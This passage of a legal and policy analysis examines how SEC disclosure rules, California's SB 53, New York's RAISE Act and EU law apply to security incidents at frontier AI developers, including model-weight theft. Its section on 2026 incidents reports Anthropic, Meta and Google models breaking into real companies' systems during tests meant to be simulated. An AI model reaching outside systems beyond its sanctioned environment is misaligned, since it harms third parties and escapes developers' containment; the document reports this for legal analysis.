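California's reporting mechanism must collect four items: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. NIS2 also requires a company to send any available traces of the intruder. An official with only California's four items would know that something serious had happened but could do little to trace a stolen file.

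Members of the public can send reports too, though the office may choose whether to review them.

### Who gets to read the reports

Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, so journalists cannot request them. The state may pass them to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government, after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets and security.

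From January 1, 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must write a yearly summary for the legislature and governor that combines the incidents and removes names. It must leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity. There are so few frontier developers that even a count of incidents by type might identify one, so the office may publish very little. The summary could also show no thefts for a year in which three labs had their model weights stolen but nobody was hurt.

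The largest penalty for failing to report is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. That is 0.05% of Halden's $2 billion annual revenue. Under the AI Act, the European Commission could fine Halden up to about 60 times as much.

The state can also learn of incidents from employees. SB 53 protects staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. For this purpose, it defines those incidents more broadly, to include access to or theft of weights that leads to property loss. The broader definition helps determine which employees the law protects, and probably brings in people who guard the weights, but it does not expand what the company must report.

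The law protects a disclosure by those employees only if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated SB 53. An engineer who knew of an unreported theft could go to the attorney general if the company had ignored its own framework or lied about it. If the company had followed a weak framework and said nothing, the engineer would have to show reasonable grounds for thinking the stolen model was dangerous. The law might have protected Leopold Aschenbrenner's complaint to OpenAI's board about the company's security, but it would not have covered sharing a document with outside researchers.

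### New York's version

An early New York State Senate draft of the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, was tougher than the eventual law. It would have required developers to report the theft of a frontier model's weights, or unauthorized access to them, within 72 hours if the event gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", even if nobody had been injured. The draft allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for later ones.

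That was a better test than either of California's, because it would have excluded cases where an employee merely had the wrong folder permissions and included a theft by a foreign intelligence service.

It did not survive the amendments to New York's RAISE Act. The legislature passed the bill in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19 after lawmakers agreed to amend it. She signed the amended version on March 27, 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The current text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, lists the same four kinds of incident as California's SB 53, with the same condition on the theft of weights, and uses the same thresholds for computing power and revenue. It applies to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, which should include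 any chatbot available there.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Normal deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after determining that it happened, or learning enough to reasonably believe so |
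| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | Same |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| First yearly summary | 2027 | 2028 |
| Theft of weights that has hurt nobody | Not reportable | Not reportable |

Suppose Halden confirms on February 1, 2027 that a thief has copied its weights. It does not yet have to report the theft to either state. On May 3, police tell Halden that criminals used the copy to shut down a hospital's computers and that a patient died as a result. Halden has until May 6 to report to New York and until May 18 to report to California. If the criminals are still attacking hospitals, it must also alert an appropriate authority by May 4. The two states would learn of the theft more than three months after Halden confirmed it.

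New York's shorter deadline helps when a developer is losing control of a model, but it makes little difference when a model is stolen, because most of the delay comes before the reporting period begins.

A developer may know very little about what a thief has done to its model. When Hochul signed the original bill, she addressed a related problem in her statement, saying that a report about a model modified by an unaffiliated third party could describe the limits of what the developer knew. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes the passage.

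New York also requires large developers to file a statement every two years naming their owners. A privately held developer must list everyone with a stake of 5% or more, while one whose parent is publicly traded only has to list owners of 50% or more. This is one of the few rules that require a private lab to disclose more than a public company, presumably because shareholders' SEC filings already identify the large owners of listed companies.

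The new office can write further rules, including rules on what developers must report after a critical safety incident. It might use that power to collect better technical detail. It is less likely to be able to require reports of harmless thefts, because the legislature has defined what an incident is.

### The federal effort to override state laws

The Trump administration objects to separate AI laws in each state. In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to include a multi-year ban on state AI regulation in a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. In December Trump signed an executive order against state AI regulation. Hochul signed the RAISE Act days later, as the National Law Review noted.

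The order told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and it used federal funding to put pressure on states. It could not cancel a state law by itself, because *preemption*, the constitutional principle that valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, generally requires an act of Congress or a regulation Congress has authorized. In April 2026 Wiley described the RAISE Act as in tension with the administration's push for a single federal law.

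Congress does not appear to have passed such a law by early December 2026. SB 53 remains in force, and the RAISE Act is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. Congress could still preempt both, and SB 53, under its own terms, does not apply where federal law preempts it.

California and New York can also each designate a federal reporting requirement as a substitute for their own, if it is at least roughly as strict and aims to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk. CIRCIA might not qualify, because Congress wrote it to protect infrastructure from hackers. A developer that used a federal substitute in New York would still have to send the state a copy of each report.

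A federal override would have a limited effect on the reporting of stolen weights, because neither state requires a report unless the theft leads to serious harm. The greater loss would be the published frameworks, the only documents in which American law requires AI developers to describe how they protect their weights and then to follow what they described.

### The White House Accord

The administration's own approach relies on promises from AI companies. On September 29, 2026, Trump signed an AI safety accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, as Robles (2026) reported in *White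 House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, more critically described the terms as an invitation to companies to "police yourselves".

The accord originally had no deadlines. The companies agreed on some in early December at a meeting with the administration's AI task force, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also aim to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the task force. He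 chaired the SEC when it issued its 2018 guidance on disclosing cyber incidents.

An outside auditor who examined how a lab stored its weights might find a weakness, or even a theft, that the lab had missed. This could be especially useful at OpenAI, which is still private. But the companies have only promised to hire auditors by the end of the year, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

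None of the accord's published commitments requires a company to report an incident to the government, its customers or the public. If one of the six companies lost its best model in February 2027, its safety team, auditor and board committee might all know, but none of them would have to tell anyone else under the accord.

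## Two frontier developers become public companies, 2026

Two more frontier developers came under the SEC's incident disclosure rule in 2026 by going public, while Congress and the states debated laws written for AI. SpaceX, which owns xAI, went public in June, and Anthropic followed in November.

### How the two companies listed

xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, came under the rule through its owner. SpaceX, a rocket and satellite company, acquired it on February 2, 2026, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Elon Musk controlled both companies and neither was public, so the merger did not give xAI any new duty to investors at large. The share sale did. SpaceX's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Pricing of Initial Public Offering* (2026) set the price at $135 for each of about 556 million shares, or about $75 billion in total,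 with trading on Nasdaq expected from June 12. Since then, a break-in at xAI has counted as a break-in at a public company.

On June 1, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement to the SEC. SEC staff comment on such drafts before they become public, and a company can withdraw without publishing anything. The public version followed on October 26, when Anthropic (2026) said it planned to list on Nasdaq. Trading began on November 19. Revell (2026) reported in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* that the initial public offering was the largest ever, ahead of SpaceX's, and that Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the shares for individual investors.

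Those individuals cannot negotiate for information as a venture capital fund can, so they depend on what the company files. They also have little power over the managers. If they dislike what they read about security, they can sell their shares or sue, but they can't vote the founders out. Musk expected to hold about 82.4% of SpaceX's votes after the sale. At Anthropic, a special share held by the founders' company carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

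### What each company had to disclose, and when

A newly listed company first has to tell the public about its security in its prospectus, the main part of the registration statement. The prospectus must describe material risks.

A company faces stricter liability when it sells shares to the public than when it raises money privately. Private investors who sue under Rule 10b-5 have to show that the company deceived people knowingly or recklessly. In a public offering, section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 makes the company liable to buyers for a material false statement in its registration statement, even if the mistake was honest. Unlike the company, directors and the banks that sell the shares can defend themselves by showing that they investigated carefully.

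Section 11 also creates liability for leaving out a required fact, and the Supreme Court contrasted it with Rule 10b-5 on this point in *Macquarie v. Moab*. Halden, the invented AI developer, might have been able to sell shares privately without mentioning a stolen model, but it could not safely leave the theft out of a prospectus.

A court judges the registration statement as it stood on the day it took effect. Until then the company can amend it, and Anthropic warned on the cover of its first public version that the information was incomplete and might change. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that by November 3 Anthropic had filed an amended version with third-quarter results and new text on AI safety.

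The duty to report material incidents on Form 8-K, under Item 1.05, begins when a company's registration takes effect. A company cannot sell its shares before then, so the duty began no later than June 12 for SpaceX and November 19 for Anthropic. Investors read the prospectus earlier, but full liability for it starts at practically the same time as the duty to report new incidents.

The yearly description under Item 106 comes last, in the first annual report, because Form S-1 does not require it. Anthropic marked itself on the cover of its S-1 as a "non-accelerated filer", a category that includes newly listed companies and gives them 90 days after the end of the fiscal year to file the annual report.

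| Step | SpaceX | Anthropic | What investors learn about security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prospectus becomes public | By May 21, 2026 | October 26, 2026 | Material risks, including those that past incidents revealed |
| Registration takes effect | By June 12, 2026 | By November 19, 2026 | Any new material incident, within four business days of the company's decision |
| First annual report | By March 31, 2027 | By March 31, 2027 | How the company manages cybersecurity risk and who is responsible |

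(These dates follow the rules in force in December 2026, which a proposed grace period for new listings could change.)

Suppose Halden had followed Anthropic's timetable. If it had confirmed the theft of its main model on June 15, while its draft was confidential, the public might have learned of it only from the prospectus on October 26, 133 days later. If Halden had then dropped its plan to list, investors at large might never have learned of the theft. If it had instead confirmed the theft on November 9, it would have had to amend the prospectus and probably postpone the sale. If it had confirmed the theft on Monday, November 30, and judged it material that day, it would have had to file a Form 8-K by Friday, December 4.

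Section 11 gives a company that learns of a theft just before listing a strong reason to find out how important it is, even though the company has reason to hope it is unimportant. Buyers could later sue over the whole fall in the share price below what they paid, except for any part the company could show had another cause.

### What SpaceX told investors about security

SpaceX warns in its prospectus that cyberattackers might compromise valuable property, including source code and model weights, through the company's development and use of AI. It adds that its AI systems face risks of their own, such as hidden instructions that manipulate a model.

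SpaceX also acknowledges that attacks have succeeded. It states that foreign governments, organized groups and corporate spies will keep trying to get into its systems or its suppliers', and "in some cases succeed". It adds that past incidents have disrupted its operations. These admissions help it avoid Unisys' mistake of describing a known attack as hypothetical. But SpaceX gives no date, system or type of data for any incident, so an investor cannot tell whether the intruders disrupted a website for an hour or read xAI's research messages.

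The vague wording is an easy way for SpaceX to protect itself under section 11, because a general admission is almost certain to be true. If the company had written that nobody had ever breached its AI systems, it would have been liable for any material breach it had failed to notice.

SpaceX writes in the warning that a breach could erode its competitive position in launch services, satellite internet and mobile phone services, but does not mention AI in that sentence. The sentence seems to have been written before the xAI merger, or at least without taking it into account. Elsewhere, SpaceX warns that competitors might copy its AI without a breach, by training their own models on Grok's answers. That would not normally be a cybersecurity incident, although the commercial damage could resemble that of a theft.

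SpaceX also discloses that it covers losses from cyberattacks out of its own funds, so shareholders would bear the cost of a hack directly. About a fifth of its 2025 revenue came from US government agencies, so it already has to follow federal contracting rules on cybersecurity, including the defense rules. A hack that exposed defense information could require a confidential report to the Defense Department, whether or not SpaceX judged the hack material.

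### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's prospectus contains 93 pages of risks (CBS News, *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). One is that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). That risk is not the kind of trivial information that worried the Supreme Court in *TSC*, but a reader looking for a particular security failure still has many pages to search.

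The prospectus discloses incidents in which four Anthropic models got into outside systems during security tests, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic files for IPO and discloses delay in AI training* (2026). Anthropic had already made those incidents public, but it also disclosed a delay of more than a month in training a new model, which a private lab could have kept to itself.

Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who read the filing closely, was less impressed. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he argues that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly, treats problems with its models' behavior mostly as ordinary business matters, and plays down the danger in order to sound like a normal company. The criticism has some merit, but a prospectus is written for people deciding whether to buy shares, and its lawyers have to describe dangers as they affect the company. Anthropic's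 safety publications are a better starting point for readers who want to know how dangerous the models are.

Anthropic is a *public benefit corporation*, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of others its conduct affects and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. This raises an unusual legal question, because a shareholder could argue that a reasonable investor in such a company cares about a theft that endangers the public even if it costs the company little. Courts would probably still look mainly for an effect on the value of the shares, since that is what most buyers expect to be told about.

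Neither company appears to have filed a report under Item 1.05 by early December 2026. This is weak evidence about their security, because Anthropic had been under the rule for just over two weeks and SpaceX for less than six months, and few companies of any kind have filed such a report.

### The size of a material theft

Anthropic now resembles a much larger Halden. Its revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Rijo, and nearly all of it depends on its models. A $50 million cleanup after a hack would take about 0.3% of one quarter's revenue, so most intrusions into its office systems will be immaterial if judged by cost alone. The theft of its best model would more likely be material, because customers could eventually get a similar service from whoever had the copy.

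SpaceX is closer to Tolland, the invented technology group with many businesses. Its AI unit had revenue of $818 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026), compared with $18.67 billion for the whole company in 2025. If a theft cost the unit half its quarterly revenue, SpaceX would lose about $409 million, or roughly 9% of its average quarterly revenue in 2025. The likely loss is smaller because the unit includes the social network X, whose advertising sales would not necessarily suffer if somebody copied Grok.

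Current revenue is a poor guide to how much a model theft would matter to investors. SpaceX lost $4.9 billion in 2025 while seeking a valuation of around $1.75 trillion, and Axios noted how much that price depended on expected growth. Investors who are paying for future AI sales might care a great deal about a theft that barely affected this year's. SpaceX would have to judge whether the theft changed those expectations, which could depend on how Grok compared with competitors' models that month, since few people would pay for a stolen copy if it were well behind.

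### OpenAI's plans

OpenAI postponed its listing to the first half of 2027, as EconoTimes reported, and has continued to raise money privately. Item 1.05 will not apply to OpenAI until its registration takes effect.

If OpenAI submits a confidential draft, as Anthropic did, the public may see its prospectus only a few weeks before trading starts. Anthropic's shares began trading 24 days after its prospectus became public. If OpenAI lists in the first half of 2027, its first Item 106 description probably would not appear until early 2028, in its annual report for 2027.

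In its prospectus, OpenAI will have to disclose any material risk that the 2023 intrusion into its employee forum, or a later theft, still poses to the business. After three or four years, however, the company could reasonably conclude that the stolen discussions concern technology too old to matter to investors.

### Four incidents in 2026

Four events in 2026 show how these rules apply in practice. In March, outsiders found unpublished Anthropic documents that the company had left publicly accessible. Between July and September, Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed or confirmed that their models had entered other companies' systems during tests. In October, news broke that researchers from the security startup Cathedral had entered Anthropic's business systems, and police arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device at the company.

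| | Anthropic's documents | Cathedral's entry | Recording device at OpenAI | Models in outside systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1.05 at the time | No; Anthropic was private | No; Anthropic was private | No; OpenAI is private | Probably not for Alphabet or Meta; Anthropic was private |
| Item 1.05 if the developer had been public | An incident, but probably immaterial | An incident, but probably immaterial | Probably not an incident | Probably not an incident for the developer |
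| State breach laws | No, unless the files held listed personal data | Yes, if the records held listed data, such as Social Security numbers | No | Only for the entered company, if it lost listed data |
| GDPR | Only if the files held Europeans' data and exposure posed a risk | Probably, if the records included Europeans | Probably not | Mainly for the entered company |
| NIS2 | Unlikely | Possibly, if Anthropic is a cloud provider and trade secrets were at risk | No | Possibly for the entered company |
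| AI Act and its Code | No | Probably not | No | Possibly for the developer |
| California's SB 53 | No | No | No | No |
| What the developer made public | Confirmation that the model in the documents existed | Confirmation of limited access | A statement about model weights | Anthropic published detailed accounts; Meta and Google confirmed theirs |
| Who would most likely owe a report | Nobody | Anthropic | Nobody | The entered company, and perhaps the developer in the EU |

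CIRCIA is missing from the table because its reporting rule was not in force. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, would have the same entries as SB 53.

### The documents left open in March

Security researchers found nearly 3,000 unpublished Anthropic documents, including draft announcements of a model called Claude Mythos. A setting in the system that stored the files had left them public. Anthropic confirmed that the model was real and called it a step change in capability.

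This would have been a cybersecurity incident at a public company, since the SEC generally treats accidental exposure as unauthorized. Whether it was material is less obvious. A reasonable investor would want to know that Anthropic had a much stronger model, but that was good news that Anthropic was presumably going to announce anyway. The exposure spoiled the launch and caused some embarrassment about security, which would probably not be material. If the files had contained the training method, a competitor could have used them, and the incident might well have been material.

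Breach laws would have applied only to personal details in the files, and a draft announcement names few people and is unlikely to include passport numbers. NIS2 could in theory have required a report if the files contained trade secrets. But a company can claim a trade secret only if it took reasonable steps to protect it, and Anthropic would have had trouble showing this for files anyone could open.

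### Cathedral and Anthropic's business systems

Former employees of the Department of Government Efficiency, which Musk once led, founded Cathedral, which supplies AI security tools to the US government. A draft of Cathedral's report reached The Washington Post. According to the draft, as described in the Turkish state news agency Anadolu Ajansı's article *Birkaç aylık şirketin, Anthropic'in iç verilerine 12 saatten kısa sürede sızdığı bildirildi*, Cathedral's AI agents took less than 12 hours to find a way to Anthropic's meeting transcripts, pay information and internal messages, including discussions of its advanced models.

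Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached limited parts of its sales, personnel and IT systems, and said federal authorities knew about the incident. eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026) reports that the access exposed some customers' contact and account details but no model weights, source code or conversations with Claude. Anthropic accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of its *bug bounty*, a program that pays outsiders to report security flaws. Cathedral said it had followed research standards.

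That disagreement matters for disclosure. A company's bug bounty authorizes people to test its systems under set rules, so a test that follows those rules is arguably not an "unauthorized occurrence" under the SEC's definition. If Cathedral broke the rules, as Anthropic maintains, its access was unauthorized and the event was a cybersecurity incident, even though Cathedral got in through another company's software.

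The incident was probably not material. Its cost was tiny compared with $17.0 billion in quarterly revenue, and a security company that wants government customers has little reason to sell Anthropic's secrets to a competitor. But the messages could have been worth something to a less scrupulous intruder, so Anthropic would have needed to check whether anyone else had got in the same way.

The story appeared on October 26, the day Anthropic published its prospectus. Item 1.05 did not yet apply to Anthropic, but the company had more than three weeks to decide whether to amend the prospectus before its contents were fixed for the purposes of section 11. If it learned after listing that criminals had also got in, it would have to assess that break-in under Item 1.05, even if the break-in happened before trading began.

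Whether state law required notice depends on what the records contained. California would not have required it for customers' contact details and employees' salaries alone, but personnel systems often also hold Social Security numbers and bank details. New York might have required notice to its residents even if Cathedral had viewed such data without copying it.

The GDPR is the most likely to have required a report, assuming some of the customers or staff were in Europe. European regulators accept that a trustworthy recipient lowers the risk to people, which can excuse a company from reporting. But Anthropic could not easily call Cathedral trustworthy while accusing it of breaking the rules.

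The maker of the software that Cathedral broke in through might have had to consider the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, whose reporting rules cover flaws that attackers are already using. Researchers who break in to expose a weakness probably do not count as malicious, so the maker might not have had to report anything unless criminals had found the same flaw.

Anthropic's contact with federal authorities is the kind of report that CIRCIA may eventually require. The public learned of the incident because Cathedral wrote a report and a newspaper obtained it. A criminal would have had less reason to publicize the incident, except perhaps to extort money.

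### The recording device at OpenAI

On October 9, police arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in a conference room that executives used, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested* (2026). OpenAI said it had seen no sign that anyone had accessed model weights. The engineer pleaded not guilty, and the accusation remains unproven.

If it is true, the device could have captured plans for new models, security weaknesses, and how much money the company had left, all of which a competitor or foreign government would want to know. Recording those conversations would probably not be a cybersecurity incident, even at a public company, because the SEC's definition covers only electronic information systems, and a conversation in a room does not take place on one. The analysis would change if the device had also intercepted a video call or connected to OpenAI's network.

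If OpenAI is public when an intruder reads meeting notes on its servers, it must assess the theft under Item 1.05, but it does not have to if the intruder gets the same secret by recording the meeting itself. A public company might still have to disclose the loss from such a recording in its next quarterly report if it materially changed the company's prospects, but Item 1.05's four-day deadline would not apply.

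None of the other laws in the table covers spying on executives in a meeting room either, so OpenAI probably had no duty under them to report the device to anyone. The public learned about it because it became a criminal case.

### Models that entered other companies' systems

Anthropic found three cases in which its models had reached the systems of real organizations during tests where they were supposed to break into simulated networks, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026). It had reviewed more than 141,000 test records after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that helped run the tests, had left the internet available.

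Anthropic published this on July 30. It said it had found no evidence of lasting harm or that sensitive information had been stolen or exposed, and it suspended tests that could reach the public internet. On September 9 it disclosed a fourth case that its first review had missed, involving an early version of Claude, according to KSL's *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review*. Muncaster (2026) also covered the disclosure in *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*.

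Meta confirmed that one of its models had entered another company's systems during a test, as CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). Google confirmed that its Gemini model had done the same to three companies, according to The Indian Express' *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026). Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, were public companies at the time, so Item 1.05 could in principle have applied to them.

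It probably did not, because the SEC's definition requires an event to jeopardize the reporting company's own information systems or the information in them. A model running on Google's servers acts through Google's systems, which satisfies one part of the definition. But if the model enters another company's network and leaves Google's untouched, the systems in danger belong to the other company.

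One argument a lawyer could make for bringing the developer back under the rule is that the definition covers systems a company "used" as well as those it owned, and a model operating inside someone else's server is in a sense using it. That reading would have the strange result of treating anyone who breaks into a system as its user. The SEC had rented servers in mind, and a court would probably read the word that way.

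The better argument is that the integrity of a developer's own systems has failed if a model gets out of the environment built to contain it. That would be convincing if the model had switched off the developer's monitoring or altered its records, but weaker if the model had used a connection that someone left open. The developer would also have to find the event material, and none of the known cases seems to have harmed Google or Meta enough for their shareholders to notice.

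Suppose a model that Tolland is testing gets into Halden's network and damages the servers that run Halden's service. Halden loses $500 million, a quarter of its yearly revenue. It has clearly suffered a cybersecurity incident, and if it is public, it will almost certainly have to file a disclosure. Tolland has not suffered an incident, and if it compensates Halden in full, it pays 0.5% of its own revenue and may never have to mention the payment separately. If Halden is private, investors may not hear about the damage from either company.

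The same problem arises when a model enters a system without causing obvious damage. In two of Anthropic's first three cases, the organizations did not know anyone had been in their systems until Anthropic told them. A company cannot assess an incident it has not discovered, so no deadline would have started for them. Anthropic told both the victims and the public, although neither the SEC's rule nor SB 53 clearly required it to tell either. A developer less willing to embarrass itself could have chosen not to tell the victims, although it would have risked lawsuits if they found out later.

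State breach laws and the GDPR would likewise apply mainly to the company that held any exposed personal data. If the model had copied customer records into the developer's test logs, the developer would have had to consider its own obligations under the GDPR, because it would have been storing personal data it had no reason to have.

The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring the developer to report. Its Code of Practice requires a report within five days if a model's involvement has led to a serious cybersecurity breach, no matter who owns the damaged system. Anthropic and Google, which unlike Meta have signed the Code, could argue that a breach with no lasting harm was not serious, or that the Act did not cover an unreleased research model.

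SB 53 would not have applied because nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion. The law does cover some harmless cases in which a model deceives its developer, but deceiving an outsider would not have been enough. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) found no attempt at concealment in the four incidents it examined.

After these disclosures, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in a published risk report, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The company attributed the change to greater uncertainty and said the evidence probably still supported a rating of "very low". The same report disclosed a security problem that had left some Anthropic models open to access for several weeks. For about two of those weeks, these included Mythos Preview,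 one of the company's most capable models, without the filters that block dangerous biological requests.

Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. Nobody took model weights or customer data, so investors might reasonably have considered the incident immaterial. A government worried about biological weapons would have wanted to know who had used the model and what they had asked it, which neither Item 1.05 nor Item 106 requires a company to disclose.

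## The dispute over repealing, keeping or extending the rules, 2025 to 2026

Anthropic and SpaceX came under the SEC's cybersecurity rules while the agency was deciding whether to cut the rules back. According to Anagnosti and Llewellyn (2025), in *The future of the SEC’s cybersecurity disclosure rules*, opponents had first tried to cancel the 2023 rule through a resolution in Congress, which failed, and in March 2025 Republican members of the House Financial Services Committee asked the SEC to withdraw it. By then Republican appointees held a majority on the commission.

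On May 22, 2025, five financial trade associations petitioned the SEC to repeal Item 1.05, which requires companies to report material cybersecurity incidents on Form 8-K. Four of the associations represent banks, and the fifth, the Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association (SIFMA), represents brokers, investment banks and asset managers. SIFMA's *Petition for Rulemaking* (2025) gives six grounds for repeal. In April 2026 the same five associations also asked the SEC, in SIFMA's *Comment on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026), to repeal Item 106, which requires companies to describe their cybersecurity risk management and governance each year.

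Banks know a lot about hacks and about dealing with regulators that want them reported. But their arguments about the disclosure rules come from an industry with many regulators that take reports confidentially, and AI developers have very few.

### The case against Item 1.05

The associations complain mainly that public disclosure undercuts confidential reporting. Financial institutions already face at least ten federal confidential reporting requirements, by SIFMA's count. An agency that receives a confidential report can warn likely victims and share traces of the attack while the intruder still thinks nobody has noticed. A public filing, due within four business days after the company decides the incident is material, may alert the intruder.

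Consumer Reports' *Letter in Opposition to the Petition for Rulemaking* (2025), which three other groups also signed, replies by citing the attacks on SolarWinds, Colonial Pipeline and the medical payments company Change Healthcare. The public learned of each attack well before the victim had finished its repairs, but the repairs and criminal investigations went ahead. These examples show that defenders can work after an attack becomes public, though publicity may still have hindered them. Colonial and Change Healthcare also had outages that nobody could have hidden, so their cases are weak evidence about attacks in which a file is silently copied.

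The associations' argument may not apply to AI developers, because they may have no confidential report for a public one to undercut. A bank that no longer had to file under Item 1.05 would still report to its regulators. But it is hard to find another American law that would clearly require Anthropic to tell a government agency if someone copied its model weights and hurt no one. CIRCIA's rule is not in force, and California's SB 53 would require a report of the copying only if it caused a death or an injury.

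Repealing Item 1.05 would remove the deadline, though a public company's quarterly and annual reports would still have to cover material losses and risks. Halden, the invented developer, had to report the theft of its model by March 30. Without Item 1.05, it could probably have waited for its quarterly report, due on May 15, and people would have traded its shares for another 46 days without knowing about the theft.

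The associations also find the national-security delay too narrow and too slow. A company has to give the FBI or another agency detailed information when it knows least about the attack, and the Justice Department has to decide within the same four business days. Government shutdowns make this harder. Consumer Reports replies that only 28% of ransomware victims in one survey called the police, so most cases have no investigation to disrupt. That doesn't answer the objection, since the investigations that matter most are presumably among the 28%.

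Consumer Reports has a better argument against letting companies wait until an attack is over to disclose it. It cites an IBM report that puts the average time to contain a breach at 258 days. IBM's figure includes the months before the victim notices the breach, so the wait after discovery would be much shorter. A company allowed to wait for full containment would also decide when containment was complete.

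Critics also say Item 1.05 has caused widespread confusion. After SEC staff told companies in May 2024 to use it only for material incidents, many switched to the optional Item 8.01. SIFMA counts about 50 incident filings under Item 8.01 since then, and less than half as many Item 1.05 filings in 2025 as in 2024. It concludes that a separate item is unnecessary. Consumer Reports interprets the same shift as companies adjusting to a new rule.

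Consumer Reports' reading fits the history better. Before 2023, companies could already use Item 8.01, yet they often disclosed incidents late or not at all. A company that uses it today knows it must meet a disclosure deadline if the incident turns out to be material. Repeal would remove that duty and leave Item 8.01, which is optional.

The associations are right that it is still unsettled whether an incident can be material before it has had any material impact. AT&T and SEC staff disagreed about this. The theft of an AI model would not yet have had a material impact on the day the developer discovered it, so a clear answer from the SEC would help AI developers more than most companies.

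The associations' most vivid argument is that the rules help extortionists, who have threatened to report victims to the SEC, as AlphV did with MeridianLink. Consumer Reports thinks the threat is empty, because an immaterial incident needs no report and a material one must be disclosed anyway. But the threat works best when it is unclear whether an incident is material, because the victim then fears an inquiry whether or not it discloses. A thief who holds an AI lab's model weights can also threaten to publish them, which is a more serious threat than a complaint to the SEC and one that repeal would not remove.

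Companies also worry about liability. An Item 1.05 report is a formal filing, so investors can sue over mistakes made in the confusion just after an incident. SIFMA warns that insurers may also use an early filing to refuse a claim, though that risk hardly applies to SpaceX, which covers its own losses from cyberattacks. Consumer Reports quotes a security executive who wrote in February 2025, when the rule was only 14 months old, that the disclosures had not yet led to any lawsuit.

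If the SEC keeps the rule, the associations want it to confirm that the legal *safe harbor* for forecasts covers estimates of an incident's scope and effects. This is sensible, because a developer should be able to give its best guess about what a rival will do with a stolen model without fearing a lawsuit if that guess proves wrong. The safe harbor would not excuse a false statement about whether the thief copied the model, since that is a fact rather than a forecast.

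The last of the six grounds is that companies will discuss attacks less openly if every message might help show that an incident was material. Consumer Reports points to a June 2024 statement in which SEC staff explained that a company may discuss an incident privately with others, such as consultants it has hired to help. That settles the legal question, but it probably does not stop cautious lawyers from telling engineers to write less down.

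### A definition made for banks

As a fallback, the associations want the SEC to adopt the banking regulators' definition of an incident. An event would count only if it actually harmed a system or its data and also materially disrupted or degraded the company's operations, or was reasonably likely to. They would also drop the reference to a series of related occurrences and limit the definition to systems within the company's control. They request these changes to Item 106, but Item 1.05 uses the same definition, so the changes would presumably narrow both.

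This test suits a bank, where the worst incident is one that keeps customers from reaching their money, but at an AI developer it would miss the loss of the company's most valuable asset.

| Event at a public AI developer | Definition in force | Definition the associations want |
|---|---|---|
| Ransomware stops the service for a week | An incident | An incident |
| A thief copies the weights from the developer's own servers | An incident | Probably not, since everything keeps working |
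| A thief copies the weights from a rented cloud server | An incident | Probably not, and the developer may not control the server |
| A thief copies the weights in small pieces over several months | One incident | Probably not, and the developer could judge each piece separately |

A lawyer could argue that a cheap copy sold elsewhere "degrades" the developer's business. But the banking rule mentions lost revenue only as the result of a business line's failure, and a model that still works for customers has not failed in that sense.

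### The case against Item 106

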